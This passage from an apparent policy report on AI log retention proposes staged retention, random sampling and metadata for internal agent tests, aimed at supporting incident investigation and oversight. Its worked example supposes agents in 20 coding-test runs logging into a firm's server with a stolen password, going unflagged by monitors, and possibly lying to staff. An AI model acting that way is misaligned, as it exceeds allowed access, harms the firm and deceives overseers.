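### A staged scheme, tested on a late discovery

The scheme below combines several of these ideas for logs of internal tests and internal agents. The periods are illustrations, not recommendations.

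| Record | Kept for | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 30 days | A small internal team, internal audit and embedded evaluators |
| Logs of flagged events | 1 year, or until any investigation ends | The same people and outside investigators |
| Log extracts attached to an incident record | 5 years | Regulators and auditors, with redacted copies for victims |
| Incident record, with its earlier versions | 10 years | Anyone, with private and dangerous details removed |

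Suppose a monitor flags a run on day 12. Software immediately extends retention for that run and for any stored run that used the same server or credentials, without waiting for anyone to decide whether the event is an incident. If a reviewer dismisses the alert, the logs still stay for the year so that an auditor can check the decision. If the reviewer confirms it, staff write an incident record and attach the relevant lines of the log.

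Suppose that agents in 20 separate runs of a coding test log in to a software firm's server with a stolen password, and nobody flags anything. The firm notices the logins after 100 days and traces them to the developer. That delay is realistic, since Anthropic took at least 182 days to find its fourth incident.

The scheme fails completely here because the developer deleted the transcripts on day 30, and without a flag there was no extension, extract or incident record. The firm's own logs may record what the agents copied, but not why they did it or whether they lied to the developer's staff afterwards.

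One remedy is to keep a random sample of all runs for a year. The chance of keeping at least one of k runs is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the share sampled:

| Runs in the incident | 1% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 700, as in the Hugging Face attack | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

A 1% sample would probably miss the break-in at the software firm. A 10% sample would keep two of the 20 runs on average, enough to see what those agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning, but not how all 20 worked together.

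An outside auditor could send the developer a new random number each week to stop it from choosing convenient runs. Software would use the number to pick runs from that week's list before any of them reached the 30-day limit.

The developer could also keep metadata on every run for two years. The metadata might include the model version, the start and end times, who requested the run, the tools and outside addresses it used, the monitor's scores and a hash of the transcript. A transcript of a million tokens takes about 4 MB as plain text, and its metadata might take 2 KB. A million such runs would produce about 4 TB of transcripts and 2 GB of metadata.

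On day 100, staff could search the metadata for the firm's address and find all 20 runs. They would learn which model was responsible, who had requested the runs and how the monitor had scored them. They could not read the agents' reasoning or find out whether the agents had lied.

If the developer still had the model and the test environment, it could run the task again. This would show how the model tends to behave, but not what it wrote the first time.

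The search would find nothing if the agents had gone through another machine. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server, so metadata on their runs might have shown only that server's address. The developer would need to keep the server's connection logs for as long as it keeps the metadata.

The basic scheme stores 30 days' worth of raw logs, leaving aside flagged events. Keeping a 1% sample for the rest of the year adds 335 × 0.01, or about 3.4 days' worth, and a 10% sample adds 33.5. If cybersecurity tests produce 2% of the logs, keeping all of their logs for a year adds 6.7 days' worth. That would preserve the full record of an incident in a cybersecurity test, but it would not have helped with the break-in at the software firm, which happened during a coding test.

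Keeping every raw log for a year would take about 12 times as much storage as the 30-day scheme, and it would have saved all 20 transcripts. A large developer could probably afford that for the text logs of its internal tests. Samples are better for user conversations, where the main objection to keeping everything is privacy. Even the metadata from those conversations would need shorter retention periods, since a list of who used a chatbot and when can reveal private facts.
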